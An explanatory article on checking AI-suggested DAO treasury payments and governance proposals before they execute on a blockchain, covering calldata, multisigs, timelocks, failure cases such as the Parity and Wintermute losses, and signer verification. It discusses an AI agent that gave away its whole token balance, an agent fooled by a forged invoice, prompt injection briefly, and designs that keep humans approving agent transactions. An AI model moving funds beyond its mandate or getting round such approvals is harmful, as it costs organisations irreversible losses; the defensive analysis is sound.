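# Checking AI-suggested treasury payments and governance votes before they execute on a blockchain

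## From an AI suggestion to an executed transaction

A decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO) is a group that controls shared money or software through programs on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep in common, with no operator who could correct an entry on request. The programs are called smart contracts. *DAO-enabled decentralized physical AI* (Ballandies, Spychiger and colleagues, 2026) describes them as code that the whole network runs, so that no single party can stop it or bend its rules. The group decides what the contracts do by vote or by the joint signature of a few trusted members. A DAO's treasury belongs to a smart contract rather than a person. *DAO-AI* (Capponi, Gliozzo and colleagues, 2025), a study of AI voting from Columbia University and IBM, reports that DAOs together manage billions of dollars this way.

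AI systems now draft proposals, write the code that proposals execute, suggest payments and sometimes vote. Mistakes are hard to reverse once they execute. *Transactions*, a page in the documentation of Ethereum, the best-known smart-contract blockchain, puts the cost of altering a settled transaction at many billions of dollars. The time to check an action is therefore before it executes. Pre-execution review covers any check made after a person or an AI system suggests an action and before that action executes on chain.

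A hypothetical DAO will serve as the example throughout. It owns 20 million USDC, a token that tracks the US dollar. Two million sit in a multisig, a contract account that acts only when a set number of its listed signers approve, here three out of five. The other 18 million move only after a vote of the DAO's token holders and a two-day wait. The DAO also runs a lending market. Its AI agent (an AI system that can call tools, such as a wallet, and not only write text) makes two suggestions:

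- (a) pay a contractor 250,000 USDC from the multisig;
- (b) put a proposal to the vote that changes the source from which the lending market takes its prices.

Payment (a) would use up an eighth of the multisig's balance. Proposal (b) spends nothing at all, and could easily cost more.

### Accounts, transactions and calldata

Ethereum has two kinds of account. A private key, which is a long secret number, controls an externally owned account, and whoever has the key can sign for the account. A contract account has code instead of a key. *Ethereum accounts*, from the same documentation, explains that a contract can send messages only in response to a transaction that reaches it. A treasury contract therefore cannot pay anyone until a key holder, human or AI, sends a transaction. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI agents on blockchains, uses a formal model in which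 agents likewise affect the chain only by submitting transactions. This helps a reviewer, because every action exists as a definite string of data before it takes effect.

A transaction is a signed instruction that specifies a destination, an amount of ETH (Ethereum's own currency), a maximum fee, a nonce and, optionally, some data. The nonce is a counter. Each account can execute only one transaction with a given nonce, so nobody can collect twice by rebroadcasting a signed payment. The nonce doesn't prevent someone from signing a second payment for the same invoice.

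The data field carries the calldata, the encoded instructions for a contract. *Transactions* breaks down a real token transfer. Its calldata opens with the four bytes a9059cbb, which select a function and come from a hash of that function's name and argument types. (A hash is a short value computed from any piece of data, and it changes if even one character of the data changes.) Four bytes are too few to give every function a unique value, and several known functions share these four, so only the contract's published source code can confirm that this one is `transfer`, which takes an address and a number. Two blocks of 32 bytes follow: the recipient's address, padded with zeros, and the value 3b0559f4, which is hexadecimal for 990,206,452.

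Payment (a) would use the same function. The USDC contract records amounts in millionths, so 250,000 USDC is 250,000,000,000 units, and the calldata would end in 3a35294400. For a payment ten times as large, it would end in 246139ca800. The call would go to the USDC contract, with zero ETH attached, and the contractor's address would appear only inside the calldata. Few people can read such a string by eye, and Ethereum developers use the term "blind signing" for approving one without a readable translation.

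In an ordinary call from one contract to another, the called contract's code runs on its own data. With delegatecall, that code runs as if it belonged to the calling contract, so it can reach the caller's storage and balance, according to Blockchain Academy Mittweida, a teaching site of a German university. Developers use delegatecall for shared libraries, but a multisig that uses it to run hostile code gives that code control of everything the multisig holds.

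The other mechanism is the oracle, a contract that supplies outside data to other contracts. Smart contracts cannot fetch this data themselves, because every computer on the network has to get the same result from the same inputs, and a price on a website might change from one second to the next. *Oracles*, another page of Ethereum's documentation, describes the usual workaround, in which a component off the chain fetches the figure and writes it into a contract, where every computer reads the same number. A lending market uses a price oracle to value borrowers' collateral and decide how much they may borrow. Proposal (b) replaces the source of that price. If the new source reports too high a price, borrowers can take out more than their collateral is worth and never repay the loan, and if it reports too low a price, the market can sell off the collateral of solvent borrowers.

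### Two routes to execution, and a hybrid

Payment (a) goes through a multisig, described here using Safe, which is widely used on Ethereum. In Safe's *Propose and Confirm Transactions*, one signer assembles the transaction from a destination, an ETH amount, calldata, and a field that sets the type of call. That signer signs the transaction's hash and sends the transaction and signature to the Safe Transaction Service, an off-chain server. The other signers fetch the pending transaction from the server and sign the same hash, all before anything happens on chain.

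Once the server has collected three signatures, someone submits them with the transaction, as Safe's *Execute transactions* describes. The multisig contract verifies the signatures and calls the USDC contract. *Multi Signature Flow*, from the signing-device maker Ledger, notes that any account, not just a signer's, can execute the transaction once there are enough signatures. The contract requires no further approval after the third signature, and the basic design doesn't impose a delay before execution.

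Proposal (b) takes more steps because it goes through an on-chain vote. OpenZeppelin's *How to set up on-chain governance* describes the process using Governor, the company's voting contract. Many projects reuse OpenZeppelin's code. A Governor proposal contains a payload and a description in ordinary language. The payload is a list of calls, each with a target address, calldata and an amount of ETH. For (b), the payload might be a single call that makes the lending market read its prices from a new address.

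With the guide's settings, voting opens one day after a proposal is submitted and runs for a week. When voting opens, the Governor fixes everyone's voting power from recorded balances, so that the same tokens cannot vote twice. Token holders vote themselves or assign their power to a delegate. The proposal passes if more voting power is for it than against it, and if the "for" and "abstain" votes together reach a quorum. The guide sets the quorum at 4 per cent of all tokens because most Governors use that figure.

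After a proposal passes, someone queues it in a timelock, a contract that holds an approved action for a fixed time so that users who dislike the decision can withdraw their money first. Most governance systems set this delay to two days, according to Tally, a voting website for DAOs. The timelock, not the Governor, owns the treasury and makes the calls when the delay ends, and a DAO can let any account trigger that last step. For (b), the whole process takes at least ten days: one before voting, seven of voting and two in the timelock. The steps vary between DAOs. Olympus' *Proposal Lifecycle*, for instance, describes a separate call that opens the voting.

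The Governor computes a proposal's identifier by hashing the payload together with the hash of the description, and whoever queues or executes the proposal must supply the full payload again. If someone changes a call after the vote, the identifier no longer matches any proposal that voters approved. This is a strong guarantee that the description and the calls stay the same, but the Governor doesn't check that the description matches what the calls do. The guide's example has the description "Proposal #1: Give grant to team", and the Governor would accept the same description with a call that sent the whole treasury to a stranger.

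Many DAOs mix the routes. Members vote on Snapshot, a platform that counts votes off the chain, and the signers of a multisig then carry out the result. In the general workflow that Capponi and colleagues describe, smart contracts implement an approved decision automatically, but the hybrid lacks this step because a plain Snapshot vote moves no funds. Voters approve a text, and somebody writes the calldata, often after the vote. The DAO then depends on its signers to respect the vote and to make sure that the calldata matches the text voters approved. If the example DAO had put payment (a) to a Snapshot vote first, its multisig would still pay any address that three signers approved, whatever the result.

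### Where AI enters

An AI system can write the description, write the code or calldata, suggest a transfer, recommend or cast a vote, or hold a key. These five roles vary a lot in how much human work remains after the AI system's output and before money moves.

An AI system that writes only a proposal's description has no direct control over what happens on the chain, but its errors can do harm by misleading the people who read them. This risk may be larger than it sounds, because research that Capponi and colleagues cite finds that turnout in DAO votes often falls well below 10 per cent of eligible members, and because proposals can be long and technical. Voters short of time probably rely on the summary.

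The chain executes code and calldata, so an error in them can do damage even if no reader is misled. Xia and colleagues report that Moonwell, a lending protocol, lost $1.78 million through a misconfigured oracle, the same kind of component that proposal (b) touches. A code change connected with the oracle listed an AI tool as co-author. Moonwell did not attribute the root cause to AI-written code in its post-mortem, so the case is evidence that AI tools are being used close to critical settings, but not that one of them caused the loss.

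Multisig software can let an AI agent suggest a transfer without giving it the power to approve one. Safe's *Proposers* describes a role for addresses that can prepare a transaction and add it to the signers' queue but cannot sign it. In the example, the DAO's agent has this role and holds none of the five keys. Squads' *Permissions* describes another multisig, which has separate permissions for proposing, voting and executing. Members who join when the multisig is first set up receive all three by default, so a DAO that adds an AI agent as an ordinary member at that point also gives it a vote, unless someone removes that permission.

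To recommend a vote, the system that Capponi and colleagues built takes a link to a Snapshot proposal and gathers its text, the forum discussion, the voting record and the token's price movement around the vote. A language model then picks the option that should maximise the organisation's long-term growth and writes a justification. The paper lists a proposal's data fields as its identifiers, title, body text, choices and dates. The list leaves out encoded calls, which makes sense for Snapshot votes but means that the recommendation covers the proposal as described, not any calls that would carry it out. An AI delegate goes further and casts votes itself, using voting power that token holders have assigned to it.

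An AI agent has the most control over transactions when it holds a signing key, but how much control depends on the account's setup. Safe documents four setups for AI agents. In *Basic setup to equip your AI agent with a Smart Account*, the agent is the only signer. Safe discourages this but says many projects choose it for simplicity. *Multi-Agent Setup* describes an account with four signers, two of them AI agents, where any two signers can approve a transaction. A third setup lets an agent spend treasury or DAO funds quickly, up to a set limit. *Human approval for AI agent actions* makes the agent one of several signers and requires enough signatures that at least one person must approve.

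If an account needs *t* signatures and AI systems hold *k* of the keys, with *k* no larger than *t*, then at least *t* − *k* people must sign. An agent with one key in a 2-of-3 account needs one person to sign with it. Two agents in the 2-of-4 account can execute a transaction without any human signature, although Safe recommends including human signers there. In the example's 3-of-5 multisig, three people must sign if the agent can only propose transactions, but two are enough if the agent also signs with one of the five keys.

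Safe also claims that, with human approval, nobody can compromise the account by tricking the agent into a malicious transaction. That holds only if the signers would notice the transaction was malicious. A signer who approves whatever appears in the queue adds little protection.

An AI system with a key may review transactions instead of suggesting payments. According to Gnosis, its *Safe Watch Agent* is an AI reviewer with a signing role that submits a rejection when it classifies a transaction as malicious and can co-sign one it classifies as safe.

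### What a review can ask

"Somebody checked it" can mean four different things. The reviewer may have asked whether the payload does what the description says, whether the action is authorised, whether it is safe in the current state of the chain, or whether it is a good decision. A satisfactory answer to one leaves the other three open. For the example they come out like this:

| Question | (a) Payment to the contractor | (b) New price oracle |
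|---|---|---|
| Does the payload do what the description says? | Does the calldata call `transfer` on the real USDC contract, with the contractor's address and 250,000,000,000 units? | Does the call change the price source and nothing else, and does it point to the contract that the text names? |
| Is it authorised? | Did three of the five listed signers sign this transaction? | Did the vote reach quorum and a majority, and has the two-day wait ended? |
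| Is it safe in the current state? | Does the multisig hold enough USDC, and is the invoice still unpaid? | On the day of execution, does the new source report a price close to the market's, in the units the lending market expects? |
| Is it a good decision? | Was the work worth the money? | Is the new source more reliable than the old one? |

The contracts themselves check authorisation well, by counting signatures or votes and measuring elapsed time. But they count any valid signature, even if the signer misunderstood what they were signing. In the hybrid, the multisig contract also leaves out the Snapshot vote because it has no record of it.

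The contracts only partly protect against changes in the state of the chain. A transfer from an account with too little USDC fails. OpenZeppelin warns that outsiders or other proposals may change balances and permissions between a proposal's creation and its execution, mainly out of concern that the proposal might then fail. It is worse if the proposal still succeeds but does something different. For example, a reviewer who tested the new price source on the day of submission learned little about how it will behave ten days later, when (b) takes effect.

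Neither route has a built-in check that the description matches the calls or that the decision is a good one. A DAO has to add these checks, using human readers, software or a second AI system. Even a careful comparison of the description and the calldata can miss an error when one agent writes both. Suppose somebody replaces the payment address on the contractor's invoice before the example's agent reads it. The agent copies the false address into both the description and the calldata. The two match, the multisig holds enough money, and three signers who compare them find nothing wrong and sign. To discover that the address isn't the contractor's, somebody would have to ask the contractor through another channel.

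## How on-chain actions go wrong and when they can be undone

If the signers in the last example approve the contractor's payment with the false address, the multisig sends 250,000 USDC to a stranger, and nobody at the DAO can reverse the transfer. The loss is limited to the amount sent, but proposal (b) has no such limit. How much checking an action needs depends on how much damage an error could do and whether anyone could reverse it.

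### Six kinds of action

Most of a DAO's on-chain actions fall into six classes. The table's last column is based on how each action works and on the cases below, not on incident counts.

| Action | Speed and size of the loss | Possible remedy | Error an AI system is likely to make |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token transfer | Immediate, up to the amount sent | The recipient returns the tokens, or their issuer freezes them | Wrong decimals, wrong address or chain, stale balance |
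| Standing spending approval | Any time until the owner cancels it, up to the approved amount | The owner cancels it before anyone uses it; after that, as for a transfer | A limit far too high, or the wrong contract as spender |
| Transfer of ownership or a role | Control passes immediately, and money can follow whenever the new holder likes | The new holder gives it back, or a higher role overrides it | An address nobody can use, or removing the old holder before the new one works |
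| Parameter change | Often minutes, once traders notice | A second change, which does not recover money already lost | Wrong unit, or a missing step in a formula |
| Code upgrade | Immediate or months later, up to everything the contract holds | Another upgrade, if the contract can still accept one | A missing set-up step, or a missing check on who may call a function |
| Cast vote | None until the proposal executes | Other voters outvote it, or someone with the power to cancel stops the proposal | Voting on the description without reading the payload |

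The same mistake can be harmless in one class of action and cause severe losses in another. USDC counts in millionths, but many tokens use 18 decimal places. If the example's agent assumed 18 for payment (a), it would try to send 250 quadrillion USDC, and the transfer would fail. The DAO could instead give the contractor a standing approval, which is permission to withdraw tokens up to a stated limit. The same wrong number would then go through, because the token contract records the limit without comparing it with the balance. The contractor could take all 2 million USDC in the multisig, plus any USDC that arrives later. A reviewer who only compares balances before and after the approval executes would miss the error, because no tokens move at that point.

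An insufficient balance can't stop a mistaken parameter change either. Suppose the lending market uses prices with 18 decimal places for one of its collateral tokens, and the new source in proposal (b) supplies eight. The market will value that token at one ten-billionth of its price and treat everyone who borrowed against it as insolvent. A smaller error in the other direction also loses money. If the market lends up to 75 per cent of collateral value and the new source prices a $1 token at $2, a borrower can deposit $100 worth, take out $150 and never repay the loan. The DAO can restore the old source with another vote, which takes at least ten days, but that won't recover the $150. Moonwell's misconfigured oracle was this kind of error.

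A role is a standing permission to act on a contract, such as by upgrading it or queuing actions in a timelock. Handing over a role moves no money, so it can look minor in a list of calls. Attackers took control this way at the exchange Bybit in 2025 and the trading protocol Drift in 2026, both times with approvals from legitimate signers.

A group can also lose a role without anyone gaining it. This nearly happened in May 2026 on Arbitrum, a network built on top of Ethereum. *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026), a forum post of 24 May from the network's emergency body, describes a flaw in one of Arbitrum's timelock contracts on Ethereum. The contract had inherited a function for giving up roles, which could have removed the right of Arbitrum's bridge to propose actions to the timelock. The DAO's decisions reach the timelock through the bridge, so the DAO would probably have lost its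 normal way of carrying them out. The Security Council repaired the contract within three days of hearing about the problem, and no funds were at risk.

Mistaken votes are the easiest errors to recover from, because other people can still prevent a loss and there is usually some waiting time before one can occur. But a voter may not be able to take back a vote. OpenZeppelin's standard Governor, for example, rejects a second vote from the same account on the same proposal.

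### A payment to an address that did not work

In May 2022 the Optimism Foundation, which looks after another network built on Ethereum, sent 20 million of the network's OP tokens to the trading firm Wintermute. Wintermute had supplied the address of its multisig on Ethereum, but it had never deployed that multisig on Optimism. A multisig is a contract, and unlike an address controlled by a private key, it exists only on networks where someone has deployed it. The tokens therefore went to an address that had no code on Optimism and no private key.

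The Foundation took the usual precaution of making two test payments, and sent the rest after Wintermute confirmed them. But the tests only showed that tokens could arrive. Nobody tried sending a small amount back out, which would have exposed the problem.

Anyone who could work out how to put a contract at the address could also claim it. The address depended on the factory contract that had created Wintermute's multisig and on how many contracts that factory had made before it. In early June, before Wintermute could finish its own rescue, a stranger copied the factory to Optimism and had it create contracts until one that the stranger controlled had the right address. The stranger sold a million OP and some days later returned 17 million. Most of the money came back only because the stranger chose to return it.

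An AI system could easily make this mistake, and it is hard to catch by comparing documents because the address belonged to the payee and would have matched the invoice. To catch it, a reviewer would have had to check whether the payee could use the address on this particular chain.

### A library that nobody had set up

Parity, a company that made Ethereum software, offered a multisig wallet whose copies all ran code from one shared library through delegatecall. After a theft in July 2017, the company deployed a new version of the library but did not initialise it, so the library had no owner. A contributor suggested initialising it in August, but Parity treated the suggestion as a convenience and planned to include it in a later update.

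On 6 November 2017 a user claimed ownership of the library and then called the function that deletes it. The 587 multisigs that depended on it still held their 513,774 ETH, but the code that could send the ETH no longer existed. No later transaction could fix this, because the multisigs had no way to switch to another library. In 2018 developers formally proposed a change to Ethereum that would restore the deleted code, but it didn't win enough support, and the ETH still can't be moved.

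AI-written code could well leave out a set-up step in the same way, because the code works normally without it. Parity's multisigs ran without it for more than three months, and a test of ordinary payments during that time would have passed.

### An AI agent that sent its whole balance

Lobstar Wilde, an AI agent with a wallet and an account on X, gave away a large token holding in February 2026. According to ForkLog, its creator, the OpenAI engineer Nick Pash, had given the agent $50,000 in SOL, the Solana blockchain's currency, and told it to turn that into $1 million. Strangers then created a token in the agent's name and gave the agent 5 per cent of the supply. A few days later, someone on X asked the agent for 4 SOL, about $320, to treat an uncle's tetanus.

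*My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, by Pash (writing as pashpashpash), explains that the agent's session had recently reset, erasing any record of the gift. The agent bought about $300 worth of the token to pass on, checked its balance after the purchase, found 52 million tokens, and sent them all. It should have subtracted its balance before the purchase and sent only the difference.

Pash puts the lost holding at roughly $450,000, and ForkLog puts it at about $250,000. The recipient sold the tokens almost immediately but made only around $40,000 because there were too few buyers, according to *the 450000 lesson no one asked for*, a blog post by the blockchain company Edge & Node. A treasury that reports a thinly traded token at its market price can likewise overstate how much it would get by selling.

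It is also unclear whether the episode was genuine. *AI bot's tipping blunder hands $450,000 memecoin pile* mentions speculation on X that it was a stunt to promote the token, whose price rose by about a third afterwards. Pash, who had an interest in the story, supplied the explanation of the cause. The agent's own post said the intended gift was four dollars, which matches neither the request nor Pash's figure. The case is therefore weak evidence about how often agents fail, though it is better evidence about what a wallet without limits allows. Edge & Node add that the published post-mortem ruled out prompt injection, which is text planted in what an AI system reads so that the system treats it as an instruction. If that's right, a forgotten balance was enough to cause the transfer without an attacker.

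### When somebody did reverse a transaction

People have sometimes undone a settled transaction, or at least stopped the money from moving further. The most drastic case involved The DAO, an early investment fund on Ethereum and the source of the later term "DAO". On 17 June 2016, an attacker exploited a flaw in the fund's withdrawal code and drained about 3.6 million of the roughly 12 million ETH it had collected. The fund's code kept the attacker from cashing out for several weeks, which gave Ethereum's developers time to write new software with a one-off exception to the network's usual rules. On 20 July, this software moved the ETH to a contract from which investors could claim refunds.

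The exception worked because most of the network's operators chose to run the new software. Some refused, and their version of the ledger continues as Ethereum Classic, where the theft was never reversed. The developers could expect wide support because The DAO had held around 14 per cent of all ETH. There was no fork for the owners of Parity's multisigs, which held about half a per cent.

A more routine option is for the issuer of a stablecoin, a token that tracks an ordinary currency, to freeze it. Circle, which issues USDC, can block an address from sending or receiving the token. Some issuers can also take tokens out of a blocked address. After thieves stole $6.3 billion from the exchange Binance on 29 October 2026, the company BitGo froze some of its USD1 stablecoin in one of the thieves' wallets. On 1 December an administrator of the USD1 contract moved 27.8 million of the frozen tokens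 without the holder's cooperation. Coin Insider's *$27.82 Million in Frozen USD1 Linked to Binance Hack Moves* cautioned that blockchain records alone did not show who controlled them afterwards. Binance then confirmed that it had received the funds, according to Jeong's *Binance claws back first slice of $6.3 billion it lost*.

This was Binance's first recovery from the theft, and it was less than 0.5% of the total. Binance counted a much larger amount, about $2.85 billion, as frozen or intercepted, according to Coin Insider. Freezing can be fast, but some issuers want formal legal authority before they release anything. Binance had to get a worldwide freezing order from a court in Abu Dhabi.

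### The Arbitrum freezes

ETH has no issuer, so nobody can freeze it in that way. The Arbitrum Security Council has found another way to freeze ETH on its own network. Any nine of the Council's twelve members can upgrade the network's core contracts without a vote or a delay.

On 18 April 2026, attackers took about $292 million of rsETH, a token backed by deposited ETH, from the protocol Kelp, according to CryptoPotato's *Arbitrum Freezes $70 Million in ETH Linked to KelpDAO Exploit*. They deposited most of it as collateral with the lending protocol Aave and borrowed ETH, of which 30,766, about $71 million, was on Arbitrum. The Council intervened at 11:26 pm Eastern time. CryptoPotato dates this to 20 April and the Council's forum post to 21 April, probably because the post uses UTC.

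That post, also entitled *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026), describes the method. Arbitrum's Inbox contract on Ethereum receives messages for the network. In one indivisible action, the Council replaced the Inbox code with a version that could send a message in another account's name, used it to move the attackers' ETH to a holding address, and restored the old code. Only a further governance action can release ETH from that address.

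The Council needs nine signatures, so the nine votes in favour are weak evidence of what the other three members thought. Bitcoinist's *Arbitrum Acts Fast* (2026) takes them as a sign that the Council was divided. Griff Green, one of the twelve members, did describe hours of technical and ethical debate.

Several people who replied to the Council's post praised the result but worried about the method. Robby Greenfield of the site Tokedex pointed out that the power to act in anyone's name is not limited to recovering stolen money. Another participant thought the Council had set the right model by having authority to act only within a narrow scope. Greenfield is right about the code, because only the members' restraint kept the scope narrow, and no contract would have stopped nine of them from going further. Others asked the Council to publish criteria for using the power.

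Returning the ETH took far longer than freezing it. Aave Labs' *[Constitutional] AIP* (2026), written with Kelp and others, proposed on 25 April that Arbitrum's DAO release the ETH to a fund for the victims. It estimated that this would take 49 days: two weeks of discussion and informal voting, 17 days for the binding vote and the delay before it, and 18 days of waiting and message-passing before execution. One reader objected that people with open positions on Aave might not be able to wait that long.

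Creditors with court judgments against North Korea, which Kelp's bridge provider had blamed for the attack, then made a rival claim to the ETH as payment. Their lawyer, Gerstein, posted a restraining notice to the DAO in the proposal's forum thread. The Block's *Arbitrum DAO approves $70 million ETH release for Kelp DAO recovery* (2026) reports that an informal vote passed with 90.96 per cent in favour while the notice still blocked the transfer. The court later allowed a binding vote to send the ETH to Aave LLC, on the condition, which the Arbitrum Foundation passed on to delegates, that the restraint would still apply to the ETH after the transfer. The amended proposal from Aave Labs therefore named a different recipient from the one in the informal vote.

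Even this repair needed checking before it executed. In the thread under *[Constitutional] AIP*, a delegate converted the amount in the payload from hexadecimal and found it was about 0.05 ETH less than the amount in the text. Another participant first got the comparison wrong, then agreed and traced the difference to the transaction fee, which had to come out of the same account. The difference was worth about a hundred dollars, but nobody had explained it in the proposal, and the delegate worried about how a court would see it.

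The Council used the same method after the Binance theft. At 00:08 UTC on 30 October it moved 8,425.997 ETH and 74.56 million ARB, Arbitrum's own token, to a holding address. Binance asked for them back on 5 November. Coin Insider's *Arbitrum DAO Vote Could Return 8,426 ETH and 74.56 Million ARB* describes a plan to return them through another temporary change to the Inbox, this time by vote. By 2 December, two days before voting closed, 160.6 million ARB had voted in favour against a quorum of 150 million, according to CoinLab's *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum* (2026). A passed proposal would still have to wait at least 18 days, so the assets could not move before 22 December, more than seven weeks after the freeze, and a court order could hold them longer.

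### Why a small DAO cannot count on a rescue

Each of these remedies needed someone with exceptional power over the asset or the network: Ethereum's developers and operators, a stablecoin issuer, or nine council members. The example DAO cannot oblige any of them to help, and its 250,000 USDC is less than a thousandth of what Kelp lost. Ethereum has not repeated the 2016 fork, and the Arbitrum Council has power only over its own network.

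These people also had to act before the thieves moved the money. In Kelp's case, the ETH on Arbitrum did not move for more than two days, but even so the freeze covered only about a quarter of the value stolen. The Binance thieves moved other assets faster, converting 80 per cent of the stolen SOL into bitcoin to avoid freezes, according to an earlier report cited in 蕃新聞's *幣安提案Arbitrum DAO 取回遭凍結8,426枚ETH與ARB* (2026).

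A DAO may notice a mistaken payment later than a large theft. People across the industry quickly notice when hundreds of millions of dollars leave a protocol. If an AI agent pays a false address on a forged invoice, the DAO might not find out until the real contractor asks about the money, perhaps weeks later. If the DAO overpays an honest recipient, no hack has occurred, so an issuer or council would have little reason to treat the private dispute as an emergency.

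Getting frozen money released can also be expensive. Aave Labs promised to cover unlimited legal costs and liabilities for the Arbitrum Foundation, the Council's members and Arbitrum's main developer. Binance made a similar offer. Few small DAOs could credibly make such a promise, and many have no company behind them to sign it.

The victims in both cases also had other money to draw on. Travers Smith's *DeFi exploits, on-chain interventions, and the private key* (2026), a law firm's analysis, puts the relief fund for Kelp's users at over $300 million by 30 April, more than four times what the Council froze. Binance had used its own reserves to replace 90 per cent of its stolen assets by 31 October, as Financial Express' *$6.3-billion Binance crypto hack* (2026) reports. This was long before it recovered anything from the thieves.

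Most of the actions a small DAO can reverse by itself are ones that haven't cost it money yet. It can cancel an unused approval, restore a price source before anyone exploits the new one, or take back a role it granted if it kept a higher one. For payment (a), the DAO would have to notice the error and persuade Circle to act before the recipient exchanged the USDC for ETH, which takes a single transaction.

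## The case for people verifying and signing every action

A DAO that cannot count on being rescued after a bad transaction has good reason to have people inspect each action before it executes. Under the strictest version of this view, an AI system may prepare a transaction but never holds a key that can approve one. The system can infer the DAO's intentions only from the material it has read, and nobody can hold it responsible for a bad payment. A human signer can phone a contractor about an invoice, may remember that members disputed it last month, and has to answer to the members afterwards.

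The slogan "Agents propose. Humans sign" comes from Ledger. In *Don't Give the Agent the Keys* (2026), Ledger executive Ian Rogers compares an agent's identity to a credit card number, which identifies an account but not the person using it. If a stranger gains control of the DAO's agent, the records will still show the DAO's agent requesting the payment. Rogers would therefore check at the moment of payment who authorised that exact action. He wouldn't rely on the agent's explanation, because research has found that a model's stated reasoning doesn't always match how it reached its answer. He also wants the signer to approve the action on a separate device, since malware on a laptop or phone could change what the signer sees.

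Zealynx, a security auditor, describes how a treasurer might ask an agent to swap "around ten thousand" of the treasury's stablecoins if the risk is acceptable, even though the blockchain executes exact calldata. The agent must then choose an exact amount and route, and if it also signs the transaction, no person has agreed to either.

Rogers argues that the security boundary must be deterministic because AI models are not. A signing device is deterministic in his sense, but the person holding it isn't, and the signers at Bybit approved the transaction that gave attackers control. The device can prove that someone approved an action, but not that they understood it.

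Ledger also sells the devices it recommends. Safe, which makes the multisig, has the rule "If you can't verify it, don't sign it", and it refers readers who need more review to another commercial product, Hypernative Guardian. The Security Alliance (SEAL), a security group that publishes what it calls vendor-neutral guides, has less to sell, but it doesn't hold the strict view consistently. In *Execution-Path Enforcement*, part of SEAL's guidance on AI agents, munamwasi and masterfung prefer software that allows or blocks an action as the agent attempts it over older methods that assume human review.

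### What a Safe signature covers

A signer of a Safe multisig approves a message with ten fields, which George and Meissner list in the contract's source code. The first three, `to`, `value` and `data`, give the destination, the amount of ETH and the calldata. The `operation` field is 0 for an ordinary call and 1 for a delegatecall, which would let the called code take over the multisig. The `nonce` field is the multisig's counter, separate from the nonce of the account that submits the transaction.

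The other five fields (`safeTxGas`, `baseGas`, `gasPrice`, `gasToken` and `refundReceiver`) control the execution fee and let the multisig refund whoever pays it. An attacker could use them to steal. A transaction could pay the contractor exactly 250,000 USDC but also set USDC as the refund token, the attacker as the receiver, and `baseGas` so high that the "refund" takes most of the remaining 1.75 million. Safe therefore tells signers to check that these fields are zero.

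The signer's device signs a hash of the message. Bloemen, Logvinov and Evans, in *EIP 712*, define a standard way to hash structured data, and Safe applies it in three steps. Below, H is Ethereum's hash function and ‖ means "followed by":

```
domain hash  = H(type1 ‖ chain ID ‖ multisig address)
message hash = H(type2 ‖ to ‖ value ‖ H(data) ‖ operation ‖ safeTxGas ‖ baseGas
                 ‖ gasPrice ‖ gasToken ‖ refundReceiver ‖ nonce)
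safeTxHash   = H(0x1901 ‖ domain hash ‖ message hash)
```

The two type values are fixed hashes of the fields' names and types. Because the domain hash includes the chain and the multisig's address, nobody can reuse a signature for another multisig or on another chain. Safe explains that any account can submit the transaction because the final hash doesn't depend on who submits it.

None of the ten fields contains an expiry date. The Ethereum Foundation's *Multisig SOP*, a procedure for its signers, warns against signing a transaction with a nonce far above the current one, because the signature stays valid until the multisig uses that nonce. If the example multisig has reached nonce 118 and someone signs for nonce 150, that approval could stay valid for months. Signers who change their minds can cancel the approval by executing a different transaction with the same nonce.

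### Recomputing the hash on a second machine

Some newer signing devices display the transaction's fields. Others display only the domain hash and message hash, as in a training exercise by the auditor Cyfrin. Nobody can work backwards from a hash to the transaction, so the signer has to calculate the expected hashes elsewhere and compare them with the ones on the device's screen.

A common tool is pcaversaccio's script in *Safe Multisig Transaction Hashes*. On a second computer, the signer enters the network, the multisig's address and the nonce. The script fetches the queued transaction from Safe's server and prints its hashes. If malware on the first computer has sent the signing device a different transaction, these hashes won't match the ones on the device.

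This check still depends on Safe's server. Patka, Arone and colleagues point out in the SEAL guide *Safe Multisig* that an attacker who controls the server could make the script and the web page agree on the wrong transaction. They tell signers to decode and read the calldata as well. A signer can also type in the fields by hand, either in the script or in OpenZeppelin's *Safe Hash Preview*. The offline app described in *Safe Tx Hash Verifier for Mitigating UI Spoofing Risk* doesn't contact Safe's server.

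If the signer copies the typed values from the Safe web page, the comparison can show that the device received something else, but it can't show a mistake in the original proposal. To catch a mistake by the agent, the signer needs the amount and recipient from the DAO's own records.

These tools are also a practical reason to have a proposer who cannot sign. The script can't fetch a transaction until it is in Safe's queue, and normally the first signer puts it there by signing. As SEAL explains, a separate proposer lets even the first signer check the hash before signing. An AI agent can fill this role, but it may still influence the timing, because Safe allows proposers to execute a transaction that has enough signatures. The third signer should therefore assume that the payment could go out immediately.

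SEAL also advises the last signer against using the combined "sign and execute" step, since the tools don't produce the expected hashes for it. Instead, it recommends that the signer only sign and somebody else submit the transaction. That person's device will display a call to the multisig's `execTransaction` function, and SEAL asks them to decode it and compare the destination, value and data once more.

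### Clear signing

Comparing hashes and decoding calldata is slow. Clear signing, which Ledger began developing in 2023, replaces the hexadecimal on the signer's screen with a readable description. *Clear Signing* (Bruikman, 2026) announced on 12 May that a group of wallet developers, security firms and the Ethereum Foundation had launched it as an open standard, with the Foundation as steward of its registry.

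The standard, ERC-7730, defines a file called a descriptor, in which a protocol's developers specify how a wallet should present each function of their contract, such as which value is an amount and which is a recipient. The wallet gets the file from the registry and can then display "Send 250,000 USDC" and the recipient's address. Descriptors are stored off-chain, so developers can write them for old contracts without redeploying them.

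The signer now has to trust the descriptor, and a false one could label a standing approval as a payment. Sourcify's *Introduction to ERC-7730* says that a descriptor's being listed in the registry doesn't mean anyone has found it safe. A companion standard, ERC-8176, lets auditors and others publish signed statements that a descriptor matches its contract.

Coverage is incomplete because it depends on protocols volunteering, as the research firm Four Pillars notes. Wallets also have to add support, and WalletConnect, which links wallets to applications, was still urging them to put it on their 2026 roadmaps. Multisig payments are harder to interpret because the token transfer is inside the `data` field of the Safe message, and the wallet has to interpret both. Signers will probably see readable text for a USDC transfer sooner than for the function that changes the example lending market's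 price source. Even a perfect description of proposal (b) would give them only the new source's address, and they would still have to check whether its prices are right.

### Choosing signers and thresholds

*Secure Multisig Best Practices*, by engn33r, Piña and colleagues, sets SEAL's baseline at three or more signers and a threshold of 50 per cent, with seven or more signers for a multisig that holds over $1 million. *Planning & Classification*, by Patka, Arone and colleagues, suggests 3-of-5 for a treasury with $100,000 to $1 million at risk and 4-of-7 for one with $1 million to $10 million. The example multisig holds 2 million USDC and has five signers. To follow this advice, the DAO could add two signers and raise the threshold to four, or move more than half the money to the treasury behind the timelock.

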